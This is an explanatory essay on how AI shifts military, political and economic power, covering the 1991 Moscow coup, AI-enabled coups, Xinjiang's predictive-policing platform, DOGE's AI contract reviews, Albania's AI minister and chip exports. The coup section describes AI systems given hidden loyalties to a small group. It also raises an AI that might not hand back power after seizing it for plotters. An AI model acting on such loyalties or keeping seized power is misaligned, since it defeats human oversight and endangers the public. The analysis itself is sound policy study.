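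On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service, declared a state of emergency. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Formally, they commanded nearly every armed man in the country.

Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the parliament building and called for resistance. Crowds gathered to protect the building, and several tank crews sided with them. The plotters expected the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the parliament, but its officers held back, as did some army commanders. Three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles, but troops never stormed the building. On 21 August the defence minister withdrew his troops, and the coup collapsed.

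Accounts differ about who refused which orders, and after the coup failed, many officers had reason to exaggerate their resistance. The plotters were also hesitant and badly prepared. Still, the case fits Mann's separation of military from political power. The plotters held the offices that controlled the army, but they needed soldiers to obey them, and too many refused.

Soldiers who refuse to attack civilians protect them only if the refusal spreads faster than the government can find others willing to obey. In Beijing in 1989, a general declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The leadership replaced him, and other units opened fire.

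### Forces that might not refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss AI more capable than today's, able to match or surpass experts at work such as planning, weapons development and hacking. If such systems also controlled weapons, the people instructing them would have a force that had no families to worry about, did not talk to the crowd and did not fear a trial afterwards. They describe three ways a small group might gain control of such a force.

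- A head of government, military commander or company leader could openly demand systems that obey them personally.
- Someone involved in building a system could give it a hidden loyalty, which might remain in place after the army had bought it.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable AI, and so gain a large advantage over everyone who might oppose them.

The argument covers elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their power, as well as generals who overthrow a government. In both cases, the danger is that they would need fewer people to cooperate. The Moscow plotters needed the cooperation of thousands, whereas a group with automated forces that follow its orders might need only its own members.

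No army is close to this in the field. According to CSIS's paper on Ukraine, drones there generally don't find, choose and attack targets on their own, so a coup that used them would still need many willing pilots. Headquarters have changed more. With a staff of 20 instead of 2,000, fewer people might learn of an unlawful plan and report it, even though the troops carrying it out would all still be human.

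### Can other people still stop a coup?

Machines need fuel, repairs and spare parts, and Ukraine's experience suggests that advanced weapons need more of this support than simple ones. Mechanics and suppliers could therefore refuse to cooperate even where machines have replaced soldiers. Their refusal would be a serious limit in a long war but would matter less in a coup, which can be over in days, as the Moscow one was in three. A force that is ready at the start may not need its mechanics until it is settled who rules. Mechanics and suppliers would regain their leverage later, when the new rulers had to stay in power.

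Rival units are better protection. The air force, army and police usually have separate commanders, so someone who controlled one automated force would still have to face the others. This works only if the forces are independent in practice. If they all run on the same AI system, a hidden loyalty in that system or a single set of instructions could affect all of them at once.

Maven doesn't fire weapons, but every branch of the US military uses it, and it relied on one company's language model until 2026. After a dispute with that company, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would never again depend on a single model. He wanted to prevent a supplier from having too much power over the Pentagon, but using several suppliers would also make it harder for one group to control every system.

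Governments can also require human command. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. More importantly, such a rule guards against machine error, while in a coup the commander may be the danger. To prevent a coup, the rules would have to require approval from several people who did not owe their jobs to the same leader, and the weapons would have to stay inactive without that approval.

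A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* raises a different difficulty for the plotters, who would have to trust the AI to hand over power after seizing it for them and could not easily use people to control it. This could deter some plotters, and a cautious general might prefer to use soldiers. But people who attempt coups already take enormous risks, and a plotter who was overconfident about the AI could lose control of it and leave everyone else worse off.

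Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose designing AI systems that refuse to help anyone take power illegally. In one respect this could work better than relying on soldiers, because engineers could test an automated force's response in advance and give every unit the same one. Alpha's officers had to decide during the crisis without knowing what other units would do. But ministers and generals decide what an army buys, and they would have to ask for machines that can refuse, whereas human soldiers might refuse whether or not their leaders want that possibility.

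## Political power: predictive policing in Xinjiang

A government needs officials who will carry out its decisions in every town and village. In Xinjiang, a region in China's far north-west, the authorities built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a computer system that sent police and other officials the names of people to investigate. It became central to a campaign, begun in late 2016, against the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. By 2019, credible estimates put the number of people held in "political education" camps at up to a million.

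The government calls the camps vocational training centres and says they prevent terrorism. Rioters had killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, in the regional capital Urumqi in 2009, and Uyghur attackers had killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013. But much of the behaviour the platform flagged had no clear connection with terrorism.

### Data and rules

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives a detailed account of the platform. The group obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials used and had the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineer it. Someone who knew the app recognised the reconstructed screens. The researchers had no password and never connected to the central system, so they could learn what the app prompted officials to do but much less about how the system selected people.

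Machines supplied some of the data. Cameras recognised faces, and other devices detected nearby phones and computers. Petrol stations made drivers swipe their identity cards, which showed who was filling which car and how often. Gates at some checkpoints secretly copied identifying codes from people's phones. The platform also drew on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries.

Officials typed in the rest during home visits and street checks, including each person's height, blood type, bank account, relatives and religious status. The platform linked everything to the person's national identity number.

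Much of the selection seems to have followed simple "if A, then B" rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, an official had to find out why.

| What the system detected | What the official had to find out |
|---|---|
| A household used an unusual amount of electricity | Whether it had new appliances, building work, a farm, suspicious tools or no explanation |
| Someone other than the owner bought petrol for a car | Whether the driver had borrowed, bought or rented it |
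| A car disappeared from the records | Whether it was under repair, unused, sold or outside Xinjiang |
| A person stayed abroad "too long" | The country, the reason and the person's contacts there |
| A person's relative got a new phone number | Why the relative had wanted one |

The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention. They included unofficial imams and people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, as well as people who had stopped using a smartphone, seldom used their front door or had more children than the law allowed. One type covered households whose electricity meter number was missing from the data officials had collected, so a family could apparently come under suspicion because an official forgot to fill in a box.

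Experts disagree about how advanced the system was. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined leaked documents about it, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that the system substituted artificial intelligence for human judgment. Human Rights Watch thinks it may have been less sophisticated than the authorities claimed, and could not tell how much the central system used advanced algorithms. The facial recognition was certainly AI, but a rule about petrol needs only a database. Even crude rules can give a state a great deal of power if it has data on everyone and officials who act on the results.

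### From an alert to a detention

The central system sent alerts to officials' phones as "investigative missions". Officials read the details, questioned the flagged person or their family, and filled in a form, mostly by choosing answers from menus. Finally, they reported whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further police investigation. Officials often had to search people's phones as well. The app listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks (VPNs) that people use to get around censorship.

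One woman told Human Rights Watch that officials had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that new phones in the foreign country where he lived came with it installed, and the officials asked for a receipt. She sent one, but the authorities took him to a camp soon afterwards.

Checkpoints worked faster, with equipment that matched people to their records by face, identity card or phone. The alert instructed police to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man released from a police detention centre said he could go anywhere for a week, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him they updated the list every day and that he should avoid public places.

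### One week in June 2017

ICIJ obtained four secret bulletins that Xinjiang's police and party officials received about the platform in June 2017. According to one bulletin, the platform named 24,412 "suspicious persons" in a single week. Officials put 15,683 of them in camps and formally arrested another 706. That left about 8,000 people, a third of the list. Officials could not find some of them, and others had died while someone else kept using their identity cards. The bulletin described some students and government officials as "difficult to handle".

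The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that they matched every official template he had seen. The app's code also supports them, since it shows the same platform sending officials the names of people to investigate. At 15,683 a week, the camps would have taken in a million people in about 64 weeks. One week's figure doesn't show that the authorities kept up this pace, but it makes the large estimates easier to believe.

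Officials still had some discretion over the names they received, but their instructions favoured detention. Under a second bulletin, they had to put people returning from abroad into "concentrated education and training" if suspected terrorism "cannot be ruled out". A suspicion that rests on a phone app or a foreign trip is very hard to rule out, and an official who let the wrong person go could expect to be blamed.

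Detention quotas may have mattered as much as the software. According to ICIJ, later reports said that police in some southern villages had been told to detain nearly 40 per cent of adults. In those villages, the platform could have affected whom the police detained, but hardly how many.

### The work the platform created

From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 people from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit residents regularly and watch them. In October 2016 they added the "Becoming Family" campaign, which required officials to stay in Muslim homes. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse. The visitors entered what they learned into the IJOP app and similar apps. The police had to staff checkpoints and a dense network of small street-corner stations. The camps needed guards and patrols, and a leaked manual told local police stations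 to keep released detainees in sight for a year.

The weekly list of suspects, with about one name for every eight visiting officials, was probably a small part of this work. Under another bulletin from that month, security officials had to screen almost 2 million users of a phone app called Zapya, or about ten for each visiting official. Officials also had to deal with the electricity bills, borrowed cars and missing phones. One of them lamented that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were "tired and reddened".

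The software did replace some labour, because no police force could compare every driver with every car registration by hand. However, it also produced thousands of small discrepancies that the authorities would never otherwise have noticed, and each needed a person to explain it. Visiting people at home to ask about these discrepancies took as long as ever, even though finding them had become easy. So in Xinjiang the platform amplified the work of local agents much more than it replaced them.

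The app also gave superiors more control over officials by scoring them on the tasks they completed and recording their location when they submitted information. As part of the campaign, the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal, and those from ethnic minorities were at particular risk.

A village policeman who wanted to protect a neighbour could once have reported a visit that never happened. With the app, his superiors could see where he had been, and other records might contradict him. A student described a phone call in which an official asked her mother how long she had had her phone number. When her mother said 11 years, the official accused her of lying and said it was seven. A sympathetic official could still close a case by choosing "farmer" to explain a high electricity bill, but doing so was riskier than before.

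The platform's records had gaps. When it lost track of an identity card, the menu of possible reasons included criminal detention and political education. It seems that the authorities sometimes had to send an official to find out whether they had already detained the person.

### Facial recognition and protests

Xinjiang is an extreme case, but police across China have bought similar technology. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition, and whether buying it reduces later unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

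When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, these purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Local economic trouble might have caused both, so the researchers made a second estimate using only the unrest predicted by local weather combined with unrest elsewhere in China. Rain or thunder affects whether a crowd gathers, but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. The second estimate was higher, between 0.35 and 0.38.

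The weather also helped to show whether the technology worked. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues instead asked how strongly weather that favours protest raised unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. If A is the number of standard deviations by which a prefecture's stock of police AI exceeds the average, their basic estimate is

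effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23A

One extra standard deviation of AI therefore cuts the effect by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought surveillance cameras, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies had no detectable effect, which is evidence against the idea that well-run places just have both more technology and fewer protests.

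These results are good evidence that facial recognition helps the police, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, or at 5 per cent with a full set of controls. The unrest figures also depend on news reports in a country that censors them. The researchers found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, so they doubt that censorship explains the result. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

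A year after buying AI, police departments hired significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. AI seems to have replaced some officers, the opposite of what happened in Xinjiang. Both findings can be true, because a police force that mainly wants to identify protesters can use cameras for some of its surveillance, whereas a government that wants to inspect every household needs people to go inside.

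The police figures could also miss some of the labour, because Xinjiang drew its home visitors from across the public sector and they would not appear as police recruits. The main estimates on AI also leave out provincial contracts, which make up almost 40 per cent of Xinjiang's security purchases of AI.

The purchases also strengthened the companies that made the technology. Within two years of a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. Mann noticed that the Soviet state adopted techniques of control from capitalist firms. In China, police demand helped firms develop software they could sell elsewhere, so spending on political power also increased economic power.

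### Greater reach for a despotic state

Xinjiang's government already had despotic power before it had the platform. It could detain people without trial, and no independent court or free press could stop it. The platform added infrastructural power. Mann's Chinese emperor had trouble reaching people who were out of sight, but in Xinjiang few people could buy petrol or enter a mall without the authorities knowing.

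The platform also let the authorities vary the punishment. They could send one person to a camp, confine another to a home district and let a third travel to work. Human Rights Watch compares this with the rule of Mao Zedong, when people had to stay where they were registered and the police could detain anyone who left. Those controls weakened after 1979 as China's new market economy came to depend on workers who could move. With the platform, the authorities could restore much of that control while still using the labour of some of the people they distrusted.

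Mann suspected that despotic governments lose some reach because their subjects cooperate less. Evidence from Xinjiang suggests he was partly right. Many former residents said they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. The app treated giving up a smartphone as a warning sign, so some people had evidently done so. The government could get around this silence only with sensors everywhere and 200,000 visitors. Surveillance reduced the disadvantage that Mann described, but it required more labour than most governments could sustain for long.

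Fear made people cautious even when no official visited them. They did not know which apps or websites could get them into trouble, so they had to guess at the limits and stay well within them. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that this uncertainty was deliberate. In Mann's terms, the orders to officials were authoritative power, but the caution they produced spread through the population by diffusion.

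### From rules to patterns

States have long used censuses and statistics to learn about the people they govern. *Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is replacing statistics as the state's way of "seeing" its subjects, a shift "from variables to patterns, from rules to associations, from surveys to sensors". The paper is meant to guide future research, so its argument still needs testing against cases.

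In 2017 Xinjiang's platform only partly fitted that description. Sensors had become very important, but so had old-fashioned surveys, which officials carried out with forms. The 36 types of people were variables chosen in advance, and the alerts mostly followed rules. Naming individuals was not new either, since the Communist Party had kept secret files on people for decades. The main change was that machines kept adding to the files and any official with the app could search them.

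The authorities wanted to go further. In 2017 the state-owned military contractor CETC, whose subsidiary supplied the platform, opened a laboratory with the Xinjiang police. The laboratory's research topics suggest an interest in using data from phones and checkpoints to learn how people interact and predict what they will do. That would be much closer to the search for patterns that Törnberg and colleagues describe.

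Language models could help with this. The app and the bulletins date from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so they don't show how Chinese police use such models today, but they do show where the models would be useful. Officials filed written descriptions of suspicious people and events, sometimes with audio recordings. Rules about petrol or electricity can't interpret these reports. A language model could read all of them, connect those that mention the same person and flag answers that an official had copied from the previous week. This would replace some analysts and make it even harder for the visitors to protect anyone.

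AI has changed censorship sooner, for example through the classifiers in Chinese chatbots, because censorship consists entirely of reading text. Software that drafts judgments would save courts little work in a campaign like Xinjiang's, because so few cases reach a judge. In that week of June 2017, officials sent 22 people to camps for every one they formally arrested.

Patterns might also be more dangerous than rules for the people they pick out. A man flagged because his brother had filled up his car could at least explain that his brother had borrowed it. If a model flagged him for some combination of calls, journeys and purchases, he and the official at his door might not know what he had to explain. Officials instructed to detain anyone whose guilt "cannot be ruled out" would then probably send him to a camp.

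## Political power: AI in place of officials

In Xinjiang, the authorities installed software and then needed huge numbers of officials to follow up its alerts. In 2025, by contrast, the United States government cut its civilian workforce by about a tenth, and some officials proposed giving part of the work to AI. Albania's prime minister went further, at least in name, by making a chatbot a minister.

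Officials give a state much of its infrastructural power. A legislature can grant pensions to disabled veterans, but officials have to check each claim before anyone is paid. The same officials can slow down an order they think is unlawful by asking for it in writing, consulting a lawyer or leaving it at the bottom of the pile. Mann defines despotic power by a ruler's freedom from groups outside the state, so his definition largely leaves out this resistance from inside, which Kulveit and colleagues stress. The officials' resistance works like the soldiers' refusal in Moscow in 1991, though usually more slowly and with less publicity.

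A ruler who gets rid of uncooperative officials normally loses some ability to carry out policy. If AI could do their work, the ruler could remove them without that loss.

### How many people left

The Government Accountability Office audits the federal government for Congress. Its *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 people left 22 large agencies during 2025, while the agencies hired about 127,000. By January 2026 their combined workforce had fallen by nearly 256,000, or more than 11 per cent, in 13 months. The Department of Homeland Security lost about 1 per cent of its staff and the Department of Education more than 45 per cent. The hiring figure covers everyone the agencies took on, including temporary staff, so it doesn't show how many former employees came back.

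The government dismissed relatively few of them. Transport Topics' *Government Says Fed Workforce Down 317,000 Workers in 2025* (2025) gives a breakdown from the Office of Personnel Management, whose total was lower than GAO's. About 24,000 people left involuntarily and 129,000 through routine turnover. Another 144,000 accepted the "Fork in the Road", an offer to resign at a later date. It came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump set up on his first day back in office and Elon Musk ran at first.

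Employees can usually pressure an employer by threatening to quit. This employer wanted people to quit, so the threat had no force, and anyone who left in protest could no longer delay anything.

Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). That growth came before the cuts, so wider use of AI does not by itself show that AI replaced the people who left.

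The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces, had one of the clearer plans for automating work. In March 2025 a senior VA official emailed DOGE that the department received over 2 million disability claims a year and took 130 days on average to decide one. According to the email, which the investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained, a small pilot had processed 3 per cent of recent claims in under 30 days. The department wanted to raise that share to 30 per cent and beyond with AI, other automation and changes in procedure. A later GAO report still describes the VA as exploring AI to automate claims further, according to ExecutiveGov.

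### A tool for finding contracts to cancel

The VA had already used AI to decide which suppliers it could do without. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA had as many as 90,000, so its staff would have had to review 3,000 a day. DOGE sent Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care. He started on 17 March and wrote the first version of his contract-review tool the next day, with AI's help.

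ProPublica obtained the code, which worked in three steps:

1. An OpenAI model read the first 10,000 characters of a contract, about 2,500 words, and extracted details such as its number and total value.
2. The model read the same opening pages again and judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel.
3. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave the list to VA employees.

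The second step asked for judgments that the model had too little information to make.

| Instruction | What the model lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spare work that directly supports patient care | An account of what a hospital needs in order to treat patients | It flagged internet service for VA offices |
| Flag work that VA staff could easily do | Knowledge of whether the VA had the staff | It flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason |
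| Flag work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) | A definition of DEI, and most of the contract | It flagged very few |
| Check that prices are reasonable | Normal prices for government contracts | A former Treasury contracting official saw no way for it to judge |

Missing information could also count against a contract. One contract paid for maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model marked every detail "not found" but still labeled the contract "munchable" because it found no evidence of direct medical support. DOGE's corrections made this bias worse. ProPublica found that they addressed only cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

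The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. According to a VA announcement reproduced by WeSalute, all of the department's roughly 90,000 contracts were worth just over $67 billion. About 1 per cent of the contracts would therefore have accounted for more than half the money, an error that a simple check of the totals should have caught. The correct values were in public databases. Lavingia said VA staff later fixed the errors, which he blamed on a lack of time and the older models available to the department.

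### Who checked the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the VA later cancelled, including maintenance of a gene sequencer for cancer research and the analysis of blood samples for another study. This doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations. The department had begun cancelling contracts before Lavingia arrived, and it reversed some of those cancellations within a day, according to ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities*. The VA's records don't establish the cause either. Two senators said that one list it gave Congress was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", ProPublica reports.

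Lavingia says people reviewed every contract before anyone cancelled it, and that he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". The VA says its contracting experts and senior staff carried out multiple reviews. But many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision. In a round of cuts before the tool existed, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters, or about 40 words.

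To decide which contracts to cancel, the VA used to need people who knew what each one was for. Lavingia's tool did the first reading in their place, so one newcomer could sort contracts from across the department in a week. The VA still needed reviewers, and it needed contracting officers to end the contracts, because federal procedure requires them to notify the supplier in writing. Any of these people could object, but some feared losing their jobs. U.S. Medicine reports that GAO found the VA's acquisition centres also lost an average of 15 per cent of their contracting staff in 2025.

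Lavingia was no safer than the people whose judgment his tool replaced. DOGE dismissed him after he spoke to a magazine about his work.

### The humanities grants

A court has examined a similar use of AI more closely. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, writers and others, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. DOGE staff admitted under oath that they had used ChatGPT to find grants with any connection to DEI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. They had not told the chatbot how they defined DEI, according to a Washington Post article reprinted by Reader Supported News as *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

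Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in 2026 that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and permanently blocked them. The head of the NEH had signed the notices, but she found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over the choice of grants without legal power to do so, as SDNY Blog reports. A required signature restrains a government only if the signer is willing to refuse. In this case a court had to stop the terminations, after more than a year of litigation.

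The government could not shift responsibility to the software. The law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes the judge's finding that using AI does not excuse presumptively unconstitutional conduct. AI may have made the case easier to prove, because ChatGPT had written "DEI rationales" for these decisions, whereas an official who dislikes a project can invent a respectable reason for ending it. Similarly, outsiders can read Lavingia's instructions but can't find out who at the VA made the final choices.

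### Automated, abandoned or contracted out

When an agency has fewer staff, AI or contractors may be doing the work that employees used to do, or nobody may be doing it. A count of employees looks the same in all three cases, but the effects on power are very different. If AI does the work, the state keeps its reach and has fewer officials who can refuse orders. If contractors do it, a company gains some of the leverage that officials had, and if nobody does it, the state does less.

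The American cases provide the most evidence of work that stopped. ChatGPT chose which grants to end, but it did not do the research they had funded. The VA's tool often assumed that staff would take over the contractors' work, even though the department had a hiring freeze and aimed to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs. Lavingia acknowledged that some of the contracted work might be better left to outside firms.

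Contractors continued some of the work that agencies claimed to have ended. The Department of Homeland Security ended 438 contracts, wholly or in part, between January and September 2025 and said this could avoid up to $10.5 billion in costs. According to ExecutiveGov, it took back about $249 million set aside for those contracts, then committed $157 million to settlements and continuing work, leaving about $92 million. Comparing this with the $10.5 billion is somewhat unfair because that figure includes future spending, but GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026) also concludes that the department will not achieve all the savings it claimed. FedScoop (2026) reports that the department spent over $48 million more on continuing work under one partly cancelled contract.

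In another case, DOGE claimed $1.76 billion in savings from a military health contract, but GAO found that nobody had terminated or reduced it, according to Defense News (2026). After a discussion, DOGE had agreed to leave the contract alone, but it never corrected its claim.

The evidence that AI has taken over the work of departed officials is much weaker. The VA's faster claims processing is the best candidate, but the pilot covered only 3 per cent of recent claims, and the email does not separate AI's contribution from other improvements. Even if AI did replace officials there, the VA would partly be contracting out their work, since its language models came from OpenAI.

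It is also hard to say how well public services held up. CBPP, a think tank critical of the cuts, says in *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* that the government's secrecy about where it was cutting made this impossible to assess during 2025. A useful audit would compare each office's completed cases, errors, staff hours and contractor spending before and after the cuts.

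These cases complicate the argument from dependence. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government will stop needing its officials once machines can do their work. But a government also stops needing officials when it no longer wants their work done, which can happen without AI. It still depends on people for the work it does want, such as collecting taxes, and software that only picks things to cancel can't do that work.

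### Should officials be able to say no?

The efficiency case for AI is strongest where people are waiting for something. A veteran who waits 130 days for a decision gains nothing from having a person make it. Software can read every contract in a department, whereas people with a 30-day deadline would have to skip most of them. Some contracts probably deserved to be cancelled. VA Secretary Doug Collins complained that the department was paying contractors millions of dollars for slides and meeting minutes.

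There is also a democratic argument for obedient officials. Voters elect a president partly to change what the government does, and an official who stalls a lawful order because he dislikes it is overruling the voters. The US Office of Personnel Management said that Trump wanted a workforce that was "accountable, performance-driven, and focused on serving the American people".

The case for keeping officials who can object rests on their knowledge as well as their willingness to resist. Someone who has worked on a ward knows why it needs ceiling lifts. *VA's DOGE Cuts Sting and Will Reduce Efficiency*, from the watchdog group POGO, argues that some of the cancelled contracts made the department more efficient. An official with time to explain this would have served the government's own aim of efficiency. Officials must also be able to give reasons that a court can test, which is difficult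 when a decision is based on an undefined term.

The danger of replacing officials with AI depends largely on which decisions the government automates. Software that approves simple disability claims and passes doubtful ones to a person removes little discretion worth keeping. But if software chooses which research to stop funding, it replaces the people most likely to notice that a choice is unlawful. Even the claims software could become dangerous, because a later government could instruct it to reject applicants from a group the government disliked, and there might be no clerk to ask why. Published instructions, a record of every change to them and an independent right of appeal would reduce that danger, though courts and auditors usually act only after the harm has begun.

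### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Diella was supposed to solve the problem of officials' discretion, which lets them take bribes or favour their friends when they award public contracts. "Diella never sleeps, she doesn't need to be paid, she has no personal interests," Rama said, according to McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*.

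Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. Its legal status is much weaker than its title suggests. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, quotes a decree under which Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. European Western Balkans (2025) published a critique saying that Albanian law makes no provision for an AI minister. So the prime minister is legally answerable for Diella, and the agency that developed and hosts it, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), is part of his government.

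Nobody has publicly shown that Diella has decided any tender. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) still described Diella's work on tenders as a future task whose details the government had not fully set out. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised procurement. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella, the AI minister, will manage a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer have to collect their papers. A second AI system, Gjoni, will join Diella. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Rama* that procurement will also get its own administration, which adds a new office for human officials alongside the AI minister.

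So far, Albania still needs people to write tenders, judge bids and sign contracts, and they can refuse or take a bribe much as before. Diella has not displaced a human minister either. Its virtual ministry was newly created, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*, and the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has still been the one to announce plans for AI in procurement, as Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports.

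If AI does start to choose winners, evaluators will have less chance to ask for bribes, but honest ones will also have less chance to refuse to rig a tender. Power would pass to those who set the criteria and maintain the system. Kayser-Bril warns that they could favour certain bidders by altering the code or training data without leaving a trace. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama has since answered this kind of criticism by promising that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. These checks would help if the pages show why each bid got its score and someone independent of the government hears the complaints, but they would also take a lot of human labour.

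The weak point may be AKSHI. Tirana Times reports that prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, and that its director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. As of August 2026 the investigation was continuing and prosecutors had not indicted anyone. The contract to develop Diella was not among the tenders under investigation. Prosecutors also suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. An AI evaluator that nobody can bribe would not have protected him, and people willing to kidnap and threaten a bidder could do the same to the engineers who maintain the AI.

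## Who controls AI: chip exports and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The companies that build the most capable AI models have the same kind of advantage as the agency that maintains Albania's AI minister, but on a much larger scale, because campaigns, software firms, armies and ministries use their models. But these companies need chips, electricity and money from others, and governments can regulate or exclude them. Two disputes in 2026 tested how far their power depends on terms set by others. One was over sales of American chips to China, and the other was over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude.

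### What a frontier model needs

Developers train and run frontier models, the most capable of their time, on thousands of specialised processors. Making these processors starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. Chip plants then make processors that other companies design. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, designs the H200, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

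| Requirement | Main supplier | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Well over $100 million for one EUV machine |
| Chip plants | TSMC | More than $10 billion for one advanced plant |
| Processors | Nvidia | $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips sold to China in one quarter of 2026 |
| Electricity | Power companies | Up to 420 megawatts to run 600,000 H200s |

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 to enter mainland China. Nvidia's specifications give each a maximum power of 700 watts, so running them all at full power would take about 420 megawatts before any cooling, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. The prices of machines and plants show why capital matters too, but money alone would not be enough, because a rich newcomer would still have to buy its EUV machines from ASML.

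Each of these suppliers could delay the others, and each answers to at least one government. American law has the widest reach, because the United States claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American tools and software, as TSMC's plants do.

### Permission to sell the H200

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, under President Joe Biden, and later tightened the limits. It aimed to slow China's development of AI, especially for military use, and keep American companies ahead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against strict controls for years, arguing that they would hand the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei.

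President Trump changed the policy in December 2025, after a meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip is two generations behind Nvidia's newest. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing such exports by default and began to judge each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions:

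- Exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of chips shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent tester in the United States must check the chips.
- The chips incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

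The limit on shipments means China can get at most a third of the chips shipped to the two markets combined. Chips made in Taiwan would cross the Pacific twice because of the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so it was probably easier to charge Nvidia when the chips entered the country.

The future buyers had a chance to comment on these conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. The Commerce Department sent its draft conditions to Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for their views. Teter passed these views on to US agencies at the request of Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the suggested changes.

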